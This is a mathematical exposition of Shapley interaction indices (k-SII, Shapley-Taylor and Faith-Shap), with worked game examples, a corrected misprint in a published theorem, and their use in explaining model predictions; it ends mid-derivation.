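At order 3, each of the four triples receives half of a four-player interaction and each of the six pairs receives minus one sixth, as in the running example. The single players receive nothing. The shares add up to $2 - 1 = 1$ times the interaction.

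The rule also gives the step from order $k+1$ down to order $k$ in any game. The surrogate of order $k+1$ has the amounts $\Phi_{k+1}$ as its Möbius interactions and the same index of order $k$ as the original game, so only its interactions among exactly $k+1$ players have to move:

$$\Phi_k(S) = \Phi_{k+1}(S) - B_{k+1-s} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ t = k+1}} \Phi_{k+1}(T).$$

This step reverses the recursive definition, and repeating it takes an interaction down several orders. In the running example, the triple's 6 contributes 3 to each pair and −1 to each player at order 2. Order 1 has no pair terms, so each pair's 3 is split equally between its two members. Each player belongs to two pairs, so the triple's contribution to that player becomes $-1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 2$, a third of 6, as the Shapley value requires.

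Bordt and von Luxburg use such descents in their proof, following $m(T)$ along every path from $T$ down to $S$ and multiplying the Bernoulli numbers along the way. Each step removes one or more players. From a triple to a single player there are two paths, one direct and one through a pair. The number of paths doubles with each additional player in $T$, so there are eight when $T$ has four more players than $S$. Counting the sets $R$ directly avoids this doubling and needs only one sum.

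### Moving between any two orders

To go from order $k$ to a lower order $q$ in one step, we again treat the amounts $\Phi_k$ as the Möbius interactions of the surrogate. Those of groups with more than $q$ players have to move, and the weights are the ones we already have:

$$\Phi_q(S) = \Phi_k(S) + \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ q < t \le k}} w_q(s,t)\, \Phi_k(T).$$

Bordt and von Luxburg state a formula of this kind but never define its coefficients, except when the lower order is 1. In that case the sum has only the term with $j = 0$, so the weight is $\tfrac1t$ and

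$$\phi_i = \sum_{\substack{S \ni i \\ s \le k}} \frac{\Phi_k(S)}{s}.$$

A player's Shapley value is the player's own amount, plus half the amount of every pair containing the player, plus a third of the amount of every triple, and so on up to order $k$.

### The weights at orders 1, 2 and 3

Most applications need only low orders, where the weights are short expressions. For $t > k$, the table shows how much one unit of interaction among $t$ players contributes to each smaller group.

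| Order | Each player | Each pair | Each triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\tfrac1t$ | | |
| 2 | $\tfrac1t - \tfrac12$ | $\tfrac1{t-1}$ | |
| 3 | $\tfrac1t - \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t-1}{12}$ | $\tfrac1{t-1} - \tfrac12$ | $\tfrac1{t-2}$ |

At order 1, each player in the group receives an equal positive share of the interaction, and this share shrinks as the group grows. At order 2, each pair's share also shrinks, but each player's share is negative and approaches $-\tfrac12$. It is $-\tfrac16$ for an interaction among three players and $-\tfrac25$ for one among ten.

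At order 3, a player's share of an interaction among $t$ players grows without bound as $t$ increases, because it includes the term $\tfrac{t-1}{12}$. One unit of interaction among a hundred players gives each player 7.76. The players' shares then total 776, the pairs' shares −2,425 and the triples' shares 1,650, which add up to 1.

Bordt and von Luxburg give an example of a model with a large interaction of this kind, though it does not show how common such models are. Their function colours the unit cube like a checkerboard in several dimensions. With uniformly distributed data, its only effect is a single interaction among all the features that determine the colour. For a checkerboard in seven dimensions, the index of order 3 gives each of these features $\tfrac17$ of the effect, each pair $-\tfrac13$ and each triple $\tfrac15$. The values for the pairs sum to $-7$ times the effect, although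 no pair has any effect of its own.

### One interaction among ten players

Consider ten players who earn 1 if all of them are present and nothing otherwise. This is a unanimity game, and its only interaction is positive. At order 3 the shares are:

| Group | Number of groups | Share of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 10 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Pairs | 45 | −0.389 | −17.5 |
| Triples | 120 | 0.125 | 15 |
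| All groups | 175 | | 1 |

If we ignore the signs, the amounts sum to 36, which is 36 times the amount the players earn.

The large numbers arise because each triple receives its full SII. This is only one eighth, but there are 120 triples, so together they receive 15. To bring the total down to 1, the values of the pairs and single players must sum to −14. The correction leaves the pairs with a total of −17.5, which is too low by 3.5, and the single players with a total of 3.5, which makes up the difference.

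The next table shows the same game at every order.

| Order | Each player | Each pair | Each group of $k$ players | Sum of absolute amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.389 | 0.125 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.278 | 0.143 | 91 |
| 5 | −0.35 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 158 |
| 6 | −0.35 | −0.189 | 0.2 | 193 |
| 7 | 0.15 | −0.189 | 0.25 | 164 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.033 | 0.333 | 91 |
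| 9 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.5 | 26 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As the order rises, the amounts move further from the Möbius interactions until order 6, and they settle only near the highest order. A user who can compute order 3 but not order 9 may therefore get a more confusing picture of this game than order 1 would give.

At order 3, the shares of single players, pairs and triples have the signs plus, minus, plus for every interaction among more than four players. At higher orders the signs do not strictly alternate, because the odd Bernoulli numbers after $B_1$ are zero. In the ten-player game at order 6, the signs from groups of six down to single players are plus, minus, plus, plus, minus, minus.

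### What a negative amount means

In the ten-player game, no player ever lowers the worth of a coalition, and no two players are substitutes. But a reader who sees −0.389 for a pair of features in this game will probably conclude, wrongly, that the two are redundant or work against each other.

The negative amounts come from fitting a simple game to a complicated one. Suppose a player adds 1 if all nine other players are present and 0 otherwise. If each of the nine is present independently with probability $p$, the player's expected contribution is $p^9$, which stays close to zero for most values of $p$ and then rises steeply to 1.

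The surrogate of order 2 cannot reproduce such a curve. It has only pairwise interactions, so the expected contribution in the surrogate is a straight line. The line has to have the same average as $p^9$, which is the Shapley value of 0.1, and because the surrogate matches the SIIs of pairs, it also has to rise by the same amount, from 0 to 1. A line that rises by 1 and has an average of 0.1 must start at −0.4:

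$$-0.4 + p.$$

The starting point, at $p = 0$, is the amount the player receives at order 2.

At order 3 the line becomes a parabola,

$$0.35 - 3.5p + 4.5p^2.$$

The parabola has the same average, total rise and increase in slope (9) as $p^9$. These three conditions make it start at 0.35, fall to about −0.33 and then climb to 1.35. The coefficient of $p$ is the sum of the player's nine pair amounts, and its negative sign means only that the parabola falls at first, which $p^9$ never does.

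The surrogate's worths are wrong in the same way. Seven of the ten players earn nothing in the actual game, but the surrogate assigns them 0.7 at order 1, −0.47 at order 2 and −1.34 at order 3.

A defender of the index can reply that nobody should read one amount in isolation. The amounts of different orders are parts of one explanation, and the formula for the Shapley value shows how to put them together. For a player in the ten-player game at order 3, it gives

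$$0.35 - \frac{9 \cdot 0.389}{2} + \frac{36 \cdot 0.125}{3} = 0.35 - 1.75 + 1.5 = 0.1.$$

Together, the negative amounts of the pairs and the positive amounts of the triples that contain them give the player a positive share.

Bordt and von Luxburg plot the index by dividing each group's amount equally among its members and drawing, for each feature, a stack of bars coloured by group size. If a pair has an amount of 0.1, each of its two features gets a bar of 0.05. A feature's bars, counted with their signs, add up to its Shapley value. In the ten-player game, each player would have bars of 0.35, −1.75 and 1.5. Bordt and von Luxburg warn that such a plot generally does not show which features interact, because it adds up all groups of the same size.

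The reply is correct that the amounts for each player add up to the Shapley value, but that value can be computed without the index. People who compute an index of order 3 usually want to learn about particular pairs and triples, so they have to interpret the individual amounts. A value of −0.389 for a pair can mean either that the two players hinder each other or that they belong to a larger group that succeeds only together.

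Computing a higher order can help to tell these cases apart. If the game has no interactions among more than $k$ players, all amounts stay the same when the order rises. If a pair's amount changes, as it does from −0.389 to 0.278 between orders 3 and 4, at least part of it came from larger groups. The orders compared should be at least two apart, because some one-order increases never change the amounts for a given group size. In the ten-player game, for example, each player has 0.35 at both order 3 and order 4, although the whole amount comes from the interaction among all ten.

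### A misprint in the published weights

The formula for the weights appears in Theorem 6 of Bordt and von Luxburg, but with a wrong binomial coefficient. In the notation used here, the theorem gives the weight of an interaction among more than $k$ players as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-s} \binom{k-s}{j} \frac{B_j}{t-s-j+1}.$$

The coefficient should be $\binom{t-s}{j}$, because it counts the ways to choose $j$ players from the $t-s$ members of $T$ outside $S$. The order $k$ determines where the sum stops but does not affect this count.

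With three players and $k = 2$, the correct share of a single player in the triple's interaction is

$$\frac13 + 2 \cdot \frac{-1/2}{2} = -\frac16.$$

The printed formula has 1 in place of the 2 and gives $\tfrac13 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$. Three players then receive $\tfrac1{12}$ of the interaction each and three pairs receive $\tfrac12$ each, so the shares add up to 1.75 instead of 1. The next table shows the effect on the running example at order 2.

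| Group | Correct weights | Printed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 16.5 |

The values for pairs are correct because the formula for groups of exactly $k$ players uses only the term with $j = 0$, whose binomial coefficient is 1 in both versions. For the same reason, the printed formula gives the right Shapley values at order 1, the only case written out in full in the theorem. This may be why the mistake is easy to overlook.

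The copy of the conference paper on Bordt and von Luxburg's group website has the same wrong coefficient as the preprint, both in the theorem and in the last line of its proof. The line before that is correct, and they make the mistake when they count how often each interaction occurs. The proof also has a wrong sign in an intermediate formula for groups with three more players than the order. As written, that formula would at order 1 give each player three quarters of an interaction among four players, instead of one quarter.

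Neither mistake affects the paper's main conclusions. The result that the index recovers models with interactions among at most $k$ features requires only that each of these interactions be assigned entirely to its own group of features, however larger interactions are weighted. The numerical results are unaffected because Bordt and von Luxburg compute the index from the recursive definition.

The misprint matters mainly to people who write their own software. Muschalik and colleagues refer readers to Theorem 6 for converting Möbius interactions into the index, and anyone who copies its formula will get wrong amounts at every order from 2 up. The library shapiq avoids the formula by first computing the SIIs from the Möbius interactions, with weights $\tfrac{1}{t-s+1}$, and then converting the SIIs into the index of order $k$. A program that converts Möbius interactions directly into the index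 can be tested on the unanimity game of three players at order 2, where each player should receive $-\tfrac16$ and each pair $\tfrac12$.

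## Other efficient extensions of the Shapley value: Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

In the three-player unanimity game, k-SII at order 2 gives each player $-\tfrac16$ and each pair $\tfrac12$. These shares add up to 1, but many other allocations also add up to 1. For example, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair $\tfrac13$ and each player 0. Faith-Shap agrees with k-SII in this game but differs from it once four players interact. All three indices are efficient, and researchers disagree about which one best extends the Shapley value to groups.

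### What the four axioms leave open

For single players, linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency allow only the Shapley value. To see why they allow more for groups, take the unanimity game of a group $T$ with $t$ players. By the dummy axiom, a group with any member outside $T$ receives nothing. By symmetry, all subsets of $T$ with $s$ players receive the same share $a_s$. Efficiency then requires

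$$\sum_{s=1}^{\min(k,t)} \binom{t}{s}\, a_s = 1,$$

and linearity extends the shares to every other game. At order 1 there is one unknown, so $a_1 = \tfrac1t$. At order 2 there are two unknowns for every $t \ge 2$ but still only one equation.

The axioms allow an index that ignores interactions, such as the order-2 index that gives each player its Shapley value and each pair zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude it with a condition they call the baseline test, which requires an interaction among at most $k$ players to be assigned only to the group of those players. k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all pass this test. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three recover a model exactly if none of its interactions involves more than $k$ features. All three return the Shapley value at $k = 1$ and the Möbius interactions at $k = n$. They differ only in how they distribute interactions that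 involve more than $k$ players.

They also have the same relation to the Shapley value. If we split each group's amount equally among its members and add up what each player gets, we have a rule for single players that satisfies the four axioms, so it must be the Shapley value. The formula that recovers Shapley values from k-SII therefore works for every index of this kind and is not a reason to prefer one over another.

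### Shapley-Taylor

In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) replaced the recursive axiom of the SII with efficiency. To get a unique index, they added the interaction distribution axiom, which says that in the unanimity game of $T$, a proper subset of $T$ with fewer than $k$ players receives nothing.

The shares follow immediately. If $T$ has at most $k$ players, only $T$ itself can receive anything, so it gets the whole 1. If $T$ has more, only its subsets of exactly $k$ players can receive anything, and by symmetry they share equally. In terms of Möbius interactions, the index is

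$$\mathrm{ST}_k(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } s < k, \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{\binom{t}{k}} & \text{if } s = k. \end{cases}$$

For groups of $k$ players, the same amount is a weighted average of discrete derivatives:

$$\mathrm{ST}_k(S) = \frac kn \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{t}}.$$

We can also obtain this average by letting all $n$ players arrive in a random order and averaging the derivative of $S$ at the coalition of players who arrive before every member of $S$. In the running example, player 3 arrives before both players 1 and 2 in two of the six orders, and the derivative is then 8. In the other four orders it is 2. The pair 12 therefore receives $(2 \cdot 8 + 4 \cdot 2)/6 = 4$. Its SII is 5, and its chaining interaction, which uses the coalition of players outside the pair who arrive before the pair's last member,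 is 6.

The pairs 13 and 23 receive 2 and 0. The single players keep what they earn alone (4, 2 and 0), and the total is 12.

The name comes from a Taylor series. Let $g(p)$ be the expected worth when each player is present independently with probability $p$. In the running example $g(p) = 6p + 6p^3$, since the pairs' interactions cancel. Expanding around $p = 0$ and stopping after the first-order term gives

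$$g(1) - g(0) = g'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-p)\, g''(p)\, dp = 6 + 6.$$

At order 2, the first 6 is the total for the single players, and the remainder is the total for the pairs. Similarly, at order $k$, the terms below order $k$ give the amounts for the smaller groups, and the remainder gives the amounts for the groups of size $k$.

The amounts are also more stable than those of k-SII when the order changes. The amount for a group of $s$ players can change only once, between orders $s$ and $s+1$, because at every order above $s$ it equals the group's Möbius interaction. The pair 12 has 4 at order 2 and 2 at order 3, and it would stay at 2 if we added more dummy players and raised the order further.

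### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues started from another known property of the Shapley value: it is the additive game that best approximates $v$ under certain weights. They extended this to groups by asking for the amounts $F_k(S)$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subsetneq N} \mu(t) \Bigl[\, v(T) - \sum_{S \subseteq T,\; s \le k} F_k(S) \Bigr]^2$$

subject to $F_k(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$ and $\sum_{s \le k} F_k(S) = v(N)$. The weight of a coalition of $t$ players is

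$$\mu(t) = \frac{n-1}{\binom nt\, t\,(n-t)}.$$

The weights follow from axioms. Tsai and colleagues call an index faithful if it solves a least-squares problem of this form for some positive weights, and they prove that exactly one faithful index satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. Efficiency requires the approximation to be exact for the empty coalition and for all players together. Symmetry makes the other weights depend only on coalition size.

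The dummy axiom determines the remaining weights. For example, suppose players 1, 2 and 3 interact, player 4 is a dummy, and we fit a game of order 2. The best fit gives zero to player 4 and to every pair containing player 4 only if coalitions of one, two and three players have weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2, which is the ratio $\mu$ gives for four players.

The solution has a closed form:

$$F_k(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{k-s}\, \frac{s}{k+s} \binom ks \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ t > k}} \frac{\binom{t-1}{k}}{\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}}\, m(T).$$

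At order 2, an interaction among $t > 2$ players contributes $-\tfrac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}$ to each of its members and $\tfrac{6}{t(t+1)}$ to each pair.

With three players, $\mu$ gives all six intermediate coalitions the same weight. In the running example, the surrogate of k-SII at order 2 differs from the worth of each of these coalitions by 1, so its squared errors sum to 6. This is the smallest possible sum, because the total error for single players and the total error for pairs must differ by 6. Faith-Shap therefore gives the same amounts as k-SII. The Shapley-Taylor approximation is exact for single players but 2 too high for every pair, so its squared errors sum to 12.

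### One interaction among four players

At order 2, the three indices first differ from one another when four players earn 1 together and nothing otherwise. The last row of the table shows Recursive Shapley as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn modified it to pass the baseline test. This version gives $\tfrac{1}{t^2}$ to each player and $\tfrac{2}{t^2}$ to each pair.

| Index | Each player | Each pair | Total |
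|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −4/5 + 9/5 = 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Modified Recursive Shapley | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 + 3/4 = 1 |

Under the first three indices, each pair's share is an average of the pair's expected gain from being together. Any two of the four players gain 1 by being together if the other two are present, and nothing otherwise. If each of the other two is present independently with probability $p$, the expected gain is $p^2$.

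- k-SII gives all values of $p$ the same weight, and the average of $p^2$ is $\tfrac13$.
- Shapley-Taylor uses the weight $2(1-p)$, which favours small coalitions, and the average is $\tfrac16$.
- Faith-Shap uses the weight $6p(1-p)$, which favours coalitions of middling size, and the average is $\tfrac{3}{10}$.

For groups of $k$ players, the Shapley-Taylor weight is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, and the Faith-Shap weight is the density of a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $k$. In every three-player game, k-SII and Faith-Shap agree at order 2 because the expected gain of a pair is linear in $p$, and any weighting that is symmetric around $\tfrac12$ gives the same average. For players 1 and 2 in the running example, the expected gain is $2 + 6p$.

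We can also add up the shares within each coalition and compare the results with the actual worths.

| Players in the coalition | Actual worth | k-SII | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/10 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Faith-Shap has the smallest weighted squared error, 0.138, because it is defined to minimise that error. The error of k-SII is only slightly larger, at 0.146, while that of Shapley-Taylor is 0.271. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) report in *shapiq* that k-SII at order 2 also minimises a weighted error, with slightly different weights. In this game, the same least-squares problem gives the k-SII shares if coalitions of two players have zero weight.

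### Large interactions

The gap between k-SII and Faith-Shap is no longer small in a game where ten players earn 1 only if all of them are present. The next table shows the order-2 indices for this game, with the Shapley value for comparison.

| Index | Each player | Each pair | Sum of absolute amounts | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.1 | | 1 | 1.74 |
| k-SII | −0.4 | 0.111 | 9 | 1.82 |
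| Faith-Shap | −0.145 | 0.055 | 3.9 | 0.63 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.022 | 1 | 1.02 |

When error is measured with Faith-Shap's weights, k-SII at order 2 approximates this game worse than the Shapley values alone, although it uses 45 more numbers. Faith-Shap also gives the players a negative total, but as the interaction grows, this total approaches −2 and the pairs' total approaches 3. Under k-SII, the pairs' total is $\tfrac t2$, so for a hundred players it is 50, and the players' total is −49.

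### The case for k-SII

k-SII preserves the SIIs up to order $k$ and isn't meant to approximate the worths of coalitions, so these errors are not decisive. The 0.111 for a pair is its SII, which gives all coalition sizes equal weight, as the Shapley value does. Someone who accepts these weights for single players has a reason to use them for pairs. A game whose Möbius interactions are the amounts under Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap has the same Shapley values as the original game, but generally different SIIs for pairs.

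Averaging over all sizes equally has a cost, which is easiest to see in a game where the worth depends only on the number of players. Let $f(s)$ be the worth of $s$ players. When we sum the discrete derivatives of a pair over all coalition sizes, most terms cancel, and

$$\mathrm{SII}(ij) = \frac{[f(n) - f(n-1)] - [f(1) - f(0)]}{n-1}.$$

Only the first and last marginal contributions matter, and Tsai and colleagues give an example where this makes the sign misleading. Eleven relatives can each run a wind turbine that brings in 3. The family already owns one turbine, so a single relative earns 3. If $s \ge 2$ relatives take part, building costs $s + 2\ln(s+1)$ in total. (The printed revenue formula has a wrong sign, but the paper's results match this cost.) The second relative lowers the family's revenue by 1.20, the third adds 1.42, and the contributions then rise steadily to 1.83 for the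 eleventh. The SII of every pair is −0.12, because 1.83 is less than the first relative's 3. Tsai and colleagues expected a positive interaction, since each new turbine costs less than the one before.

A defender can answer that the Shapley value is just as coarse, since in such a game it equals $\tfrac{f(n)-f(0)}{n}$ for every player and ignores all intermediate coalitions. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to keep the Shapley value, but that person probably computes interactions because the Shapley value leaves out too much.

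### The case for Shapley-Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues objected to k-SII at order 2 before k-SII had that name. They considered the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$ and expected each feature to receive 1 and each pair $\tfrac c3$. Shapley-Taylor gives these amounts. k-SII gives each pair $\tfrac c2$ and each feature $1 - \tfrac c6$, which is negative when $c$ is greater than 6. They print $1 - \tfrac c3$ for each feature, but with that value the amounts would not add up to the model's output. The objection also applies to Faith-Shap, which gives the same amounts as k-SII for three features.

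Their second example is a majority vote, in which three voters earn 1 if at least two of them are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each voter 0 and each pair $\tfrac13$, which fits their view that a majority vote consists entirely of interaction. k-SII and Faith-Shap give each voter $\tfrac13$ and each pair 0. The pairs get 0 because the interaction between two voters is $+1$ when the third is absent and $-1$ when the third is present, which averages to zero. An index of order 2 has no term for the triple that could capture this change of sign.

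Because Shapley-Taylor keeps large interactions out of the smaller groups' amounts, those amounts don't depend on most of the game. At order 2, a player's amount is $v(i) - v(\emptyset)$, whatever happens in larger coalitions. Tsai and colleagues illustrate the problem with eleven people on a task that requires at least two. A group of $s \ge 2$ people earns $s$, minus 0.2 for every pair in it, and one person alone earns nothing. Tsai and colleagues expected amounts near 1 for each person and near −0.2 for each pair. The table shows the results for this game and for the wind turbines at order 2, with their SIIs converted to k-SII.

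| Index | Task: each person | Task: each pair | Turbines: each relative | Turbines: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 0.5 | −0.1 | 2.14 | −0.12 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.19 | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.29 |

In the task game, the Shapley-Taylor index of order 2 must give zero to every person and every pair, although a group of five or six people earns 3. This is because a person alone earns nothing, and all eleven together also earn nothing.

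One can reply that a single person does achieve zero, and that a user who wants to know about larger groups should choose a higher order. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest that an index which assigns all larger interactions to groups of size $k$ may be preferable for finding strong interactions of that size. They recommend other indices for emphasising all interactions up to size $k$, and they think it unlikely that one method is best for every purpose.

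### The case for Faith-Shap

Faith-Shap comes closest to the expected amounts in both games. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, call it the principled choice when an explanation must be faithful to the model, because it minimises an approximation error that neither Shapley-Taylor nor the SII minimises. They also mention that it recovers games without interactions among more than $k$ players, but k-SII and Shapley-Taylor do too.

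The least-squares fit satisfies all four axioms for only one set of weights, and these are very uneven. With ten players, an error for a single player counts 70 times as much as an error for a coalition of five. This is partly because there are 252 coalitions of five and only ten single players, but even the total weight of the coalitions of five is only about a third of the total for single players. A user who cares mainly about medium-sized coalitions might prefer equal weights, but Tsai and colleagues show that weighting all coalitions equally, including the empty one and the full set, gives a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, which is not efficient.

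Individual Faith-Shap amounts can also be hard to interpret, even when the overall fit is good. For groups of exactly $k$ players, Faith-Shap is an average of discrete derivatives, like the SII. Fumagalli and colleagues point out in *SHAP-IQ* that nobody has found a simple formula of this kind for smaller groups. The −0.145 for each of the ten players above can therefore be interpreted only as part of the whole approximation. k-SII has the same weakness and produces larger negative amounts, so only Shapley-Taylor has a clear advantage on this point.

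### Is there an axiomatic characterisation of k-SII?

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap have each been proven to be the only index that satisfies their respective axioms. No comparable theorem seems to have been published for k-SII. Bordt and von Luxburg define k-SII by its recursion, and Fumagalli and colleagues describe it in *SHAP-IQ* as an aggregation of the SII. The uniqueness of the SII depends on the recursive axiom.

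The closest published statement is in *shapiq*, where Muschalik and colleagues call k-SII the unique efficient index that coincides with the SII for groups of the highest order. This holds at order 2 if we also require linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. The SII fixes the pairs' shares of each unanimity game, and efficiency then leaves $\tfrac1t - \tfrac12$ as the only possible share for each player in the coalition.

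At order 3, the condition and the baseline test together are too weak to single out k-SII. In the unanimity game of four players, each triple must receive $\tfrac12$, so the share $a_1$ of each player and the share $a_2$ of each pair must satisfy $4a_1 + 6a_2 = -1$. k-SII has $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = -\tfrac16$, but $a_1 = -\tfrac14$ and $a_2 = 0$ also satisfy the equation.

A stronger condition singles out k-SII at every order. The amounts, treated as Möbius interactions, must define a game with the same SIIs as $v$ for all non-empty groups of up to $k$ players. The uniqueness follows from the theorem about surrogates, and the condition implies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. But it is less independent than the axioms of the other two indices, because it justifies k-SII only to someone who already accepts the SII as the right measure of interaction.

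## Using the index to explain model predictions

To explain a prediction, we first have to build a game from the model, because the model does not assign a worth to each coalition. The index values depend on how we build this game.

### From a prediction to a game

Let $f$ be a model with $n$ input features, and let $x$ be the input whose prediction we want to explain, such as one person's census record. The features are the players, and the worth of the coalition of all features is the prediction $f(x)$. For a smaller coalition $S$, we need the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, but most models cannot run with missing inputs. A value function is a rule that supplies these outputs. Each input has its own game, so a feature can receive a positive amount for one person and a negative amount for another.

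The simplest value function replaces every unknown feature with a fixed baseline value. The running example is the game we get from the polynomial

$$f(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_1x_2 - 2x_2x_3 + 6x_1x_2x_3$$

at the input $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero. Alternatively, we can average the output over random values of the unknown features. Suppose each of them is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The same model and input then give a different game:

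| Group | Möbius, zero baseline | Möbius, random values | Order 2, zero baseline | Order 2, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.25 | 3 | 3.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.625 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.625 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.125 |
| 23 | −2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 123 | 6 | 0.75 | | |
| Total | 12 | 8.25 | 12 | 8.25 |

The total is smaller because only the difference from the model's average output, 3.75, remains to be divided. The Möbius interaction of features 2 and 3 also changes sign. It is −2 with a zero baseline, which sets feature 1 to 0. When random values are used instead, feature 1 is 1 half the time, and its positive effect on the pair's interaction outweighs the −2.

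The players need not be features. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses the settings of a learning algorithm as players and defines several games on them. In one game, the settings in $S$ take the values of an already tuned configuration and the others keep their defaults. In another, the worth of $S$ is the best performance achievable by tuning only the settings in $S$. For a transformer language model, the initial learning rate accounted for most of the improvement in the first game. In the second, the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum had equal importance and a negative interaction, because tuning either one brings a similar improvement. *HyperSHAP* allows any order-$k$ index and uses Faith-Shap as its example, so its results are not specifically evidence about k-SII.

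### Observational and interventional values

Bordt and von Luxburg consider two value functions, both of which average over the data. Let $z$ be a random data point. The interventional value keeps the known features of $x$ and takes all the others from $z$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(x_S, z_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

The observational value averages only over data points that agree with $x$ on the known features:

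$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The observational and interventional values are equal if the features are independent. If the features are correlated, the known ones carry information about the unknown ones, and only the observational value takes this into account. Suppose the known features show that a person is a surgeon. The observational value averages over the ages and education levels of surgeons, while the interventional value averages over those of the whole population and so includes surgeons who never finished school.

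The main objection to interventional values is that they rely on such synthetic inputs, and a model's output for a combination that never occurs may be meaningless. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, reply that the output for these inputs is part of what an interventional value is meant to measure, not an error in approximating something else. This is a good answer for someone studying how a model computes its output, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to learn about the people in the data.

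Observational values have the opposite weakness. They can give a non-zero effect to a feature the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one the model does use, as *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves for a class of models. Interventional values give the unused feature an effect of zero.

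Both value functions have two properties in common: $v(N) = f(x)$, and $v(S)$ depends only on the values of the features in $S$. The Möbius interaction $m(S)$ therefore also depends only on these values, and we can write it as a function $f_S(x_S)$. Adding up the Möbius interactions gives

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x_S).$$

Bordt and von Luxburg call this sum the Shapley-GAM, after generalized additive models (GAMs), which are sums of terms that each depend on only a few features. They also prove the converse, that if $f$ is written as any such sum and $v(S)$ is the total of the terms whose features all belong to $S$, then the Möbius interactions of $v$ are the terms of that sum. Choosing a value function is thus the same as choosing how to split the model into terms.

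### The recovery theorem

Suppose a model is a sum of terms that each depend on at most $k$ features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order $k$ then all equal the terms of the Shapley-GAM, $\Phi_k(S) = f_S(x_S)$, under either of two conditions:

- the value function is interventional, or
- the value function is observational and the features are independent.

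For the proof, we only need to show that the game is $k$-additive, since all three indices return the Möbius interactions of such a game. Let $g_T$ be one term of the model, where $T$ has at most $k$ features, and let $S$ be a group of more than $k$ features. Some feature $i$ in $S$ is not in $T$, so learning $x_i$ does not change the expected value of $g_T$, whichever other features are known. The Möbius interaction of $S$ is an alternating sum in which coalitions that differ only in $i$ have opposite signs, so the contributions of $g_T$ cancel. The same holds for every other term, so $m(S) = 0$.

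The recovered terms need not be the ones in the model's formula. Take $f = x_1x_2$ with independent features that both have a mean of 1. The Shapley-GAM is

$$x_1x_2 = 1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1).$$

The index of order 2 gives feature 1 the amount $x_1 - 1$, although the formula has no term in $x_1$ alone. The output rises with $x_1$ on average over $x_2$, and the index assigns this average effect to feature 1. The theorem guarantees a correct way of expressing the model with at most $k$ features per term. At order 1, this expression is unique up to constants. If the model is $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $g_i(x_i)$ minus its mean.

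Bordt and von Luxburg checked this case with standard software by training a GAM without interactions to predict from census data whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They estimated Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, a sampling method for interventional values. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve, which is a step function. The gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere, but the Shapley values recovered the height of each step because they depend on the model's output at $x$ and its averages, not on how the output changes near $x$.

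### When correlation creates an interaction

The independence condition for observational values is necessary. Bordt and von Luxburg show this with the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. If only $x_1$ is known, the expected value of $x_2$ is $\rho x_1$. The observational worths are therefore

$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \quad v(1) = (1+\rho)x_1, \quad v(2) = (1+\rho)x_2, \quad v(12) = x_1 + x_2,$$

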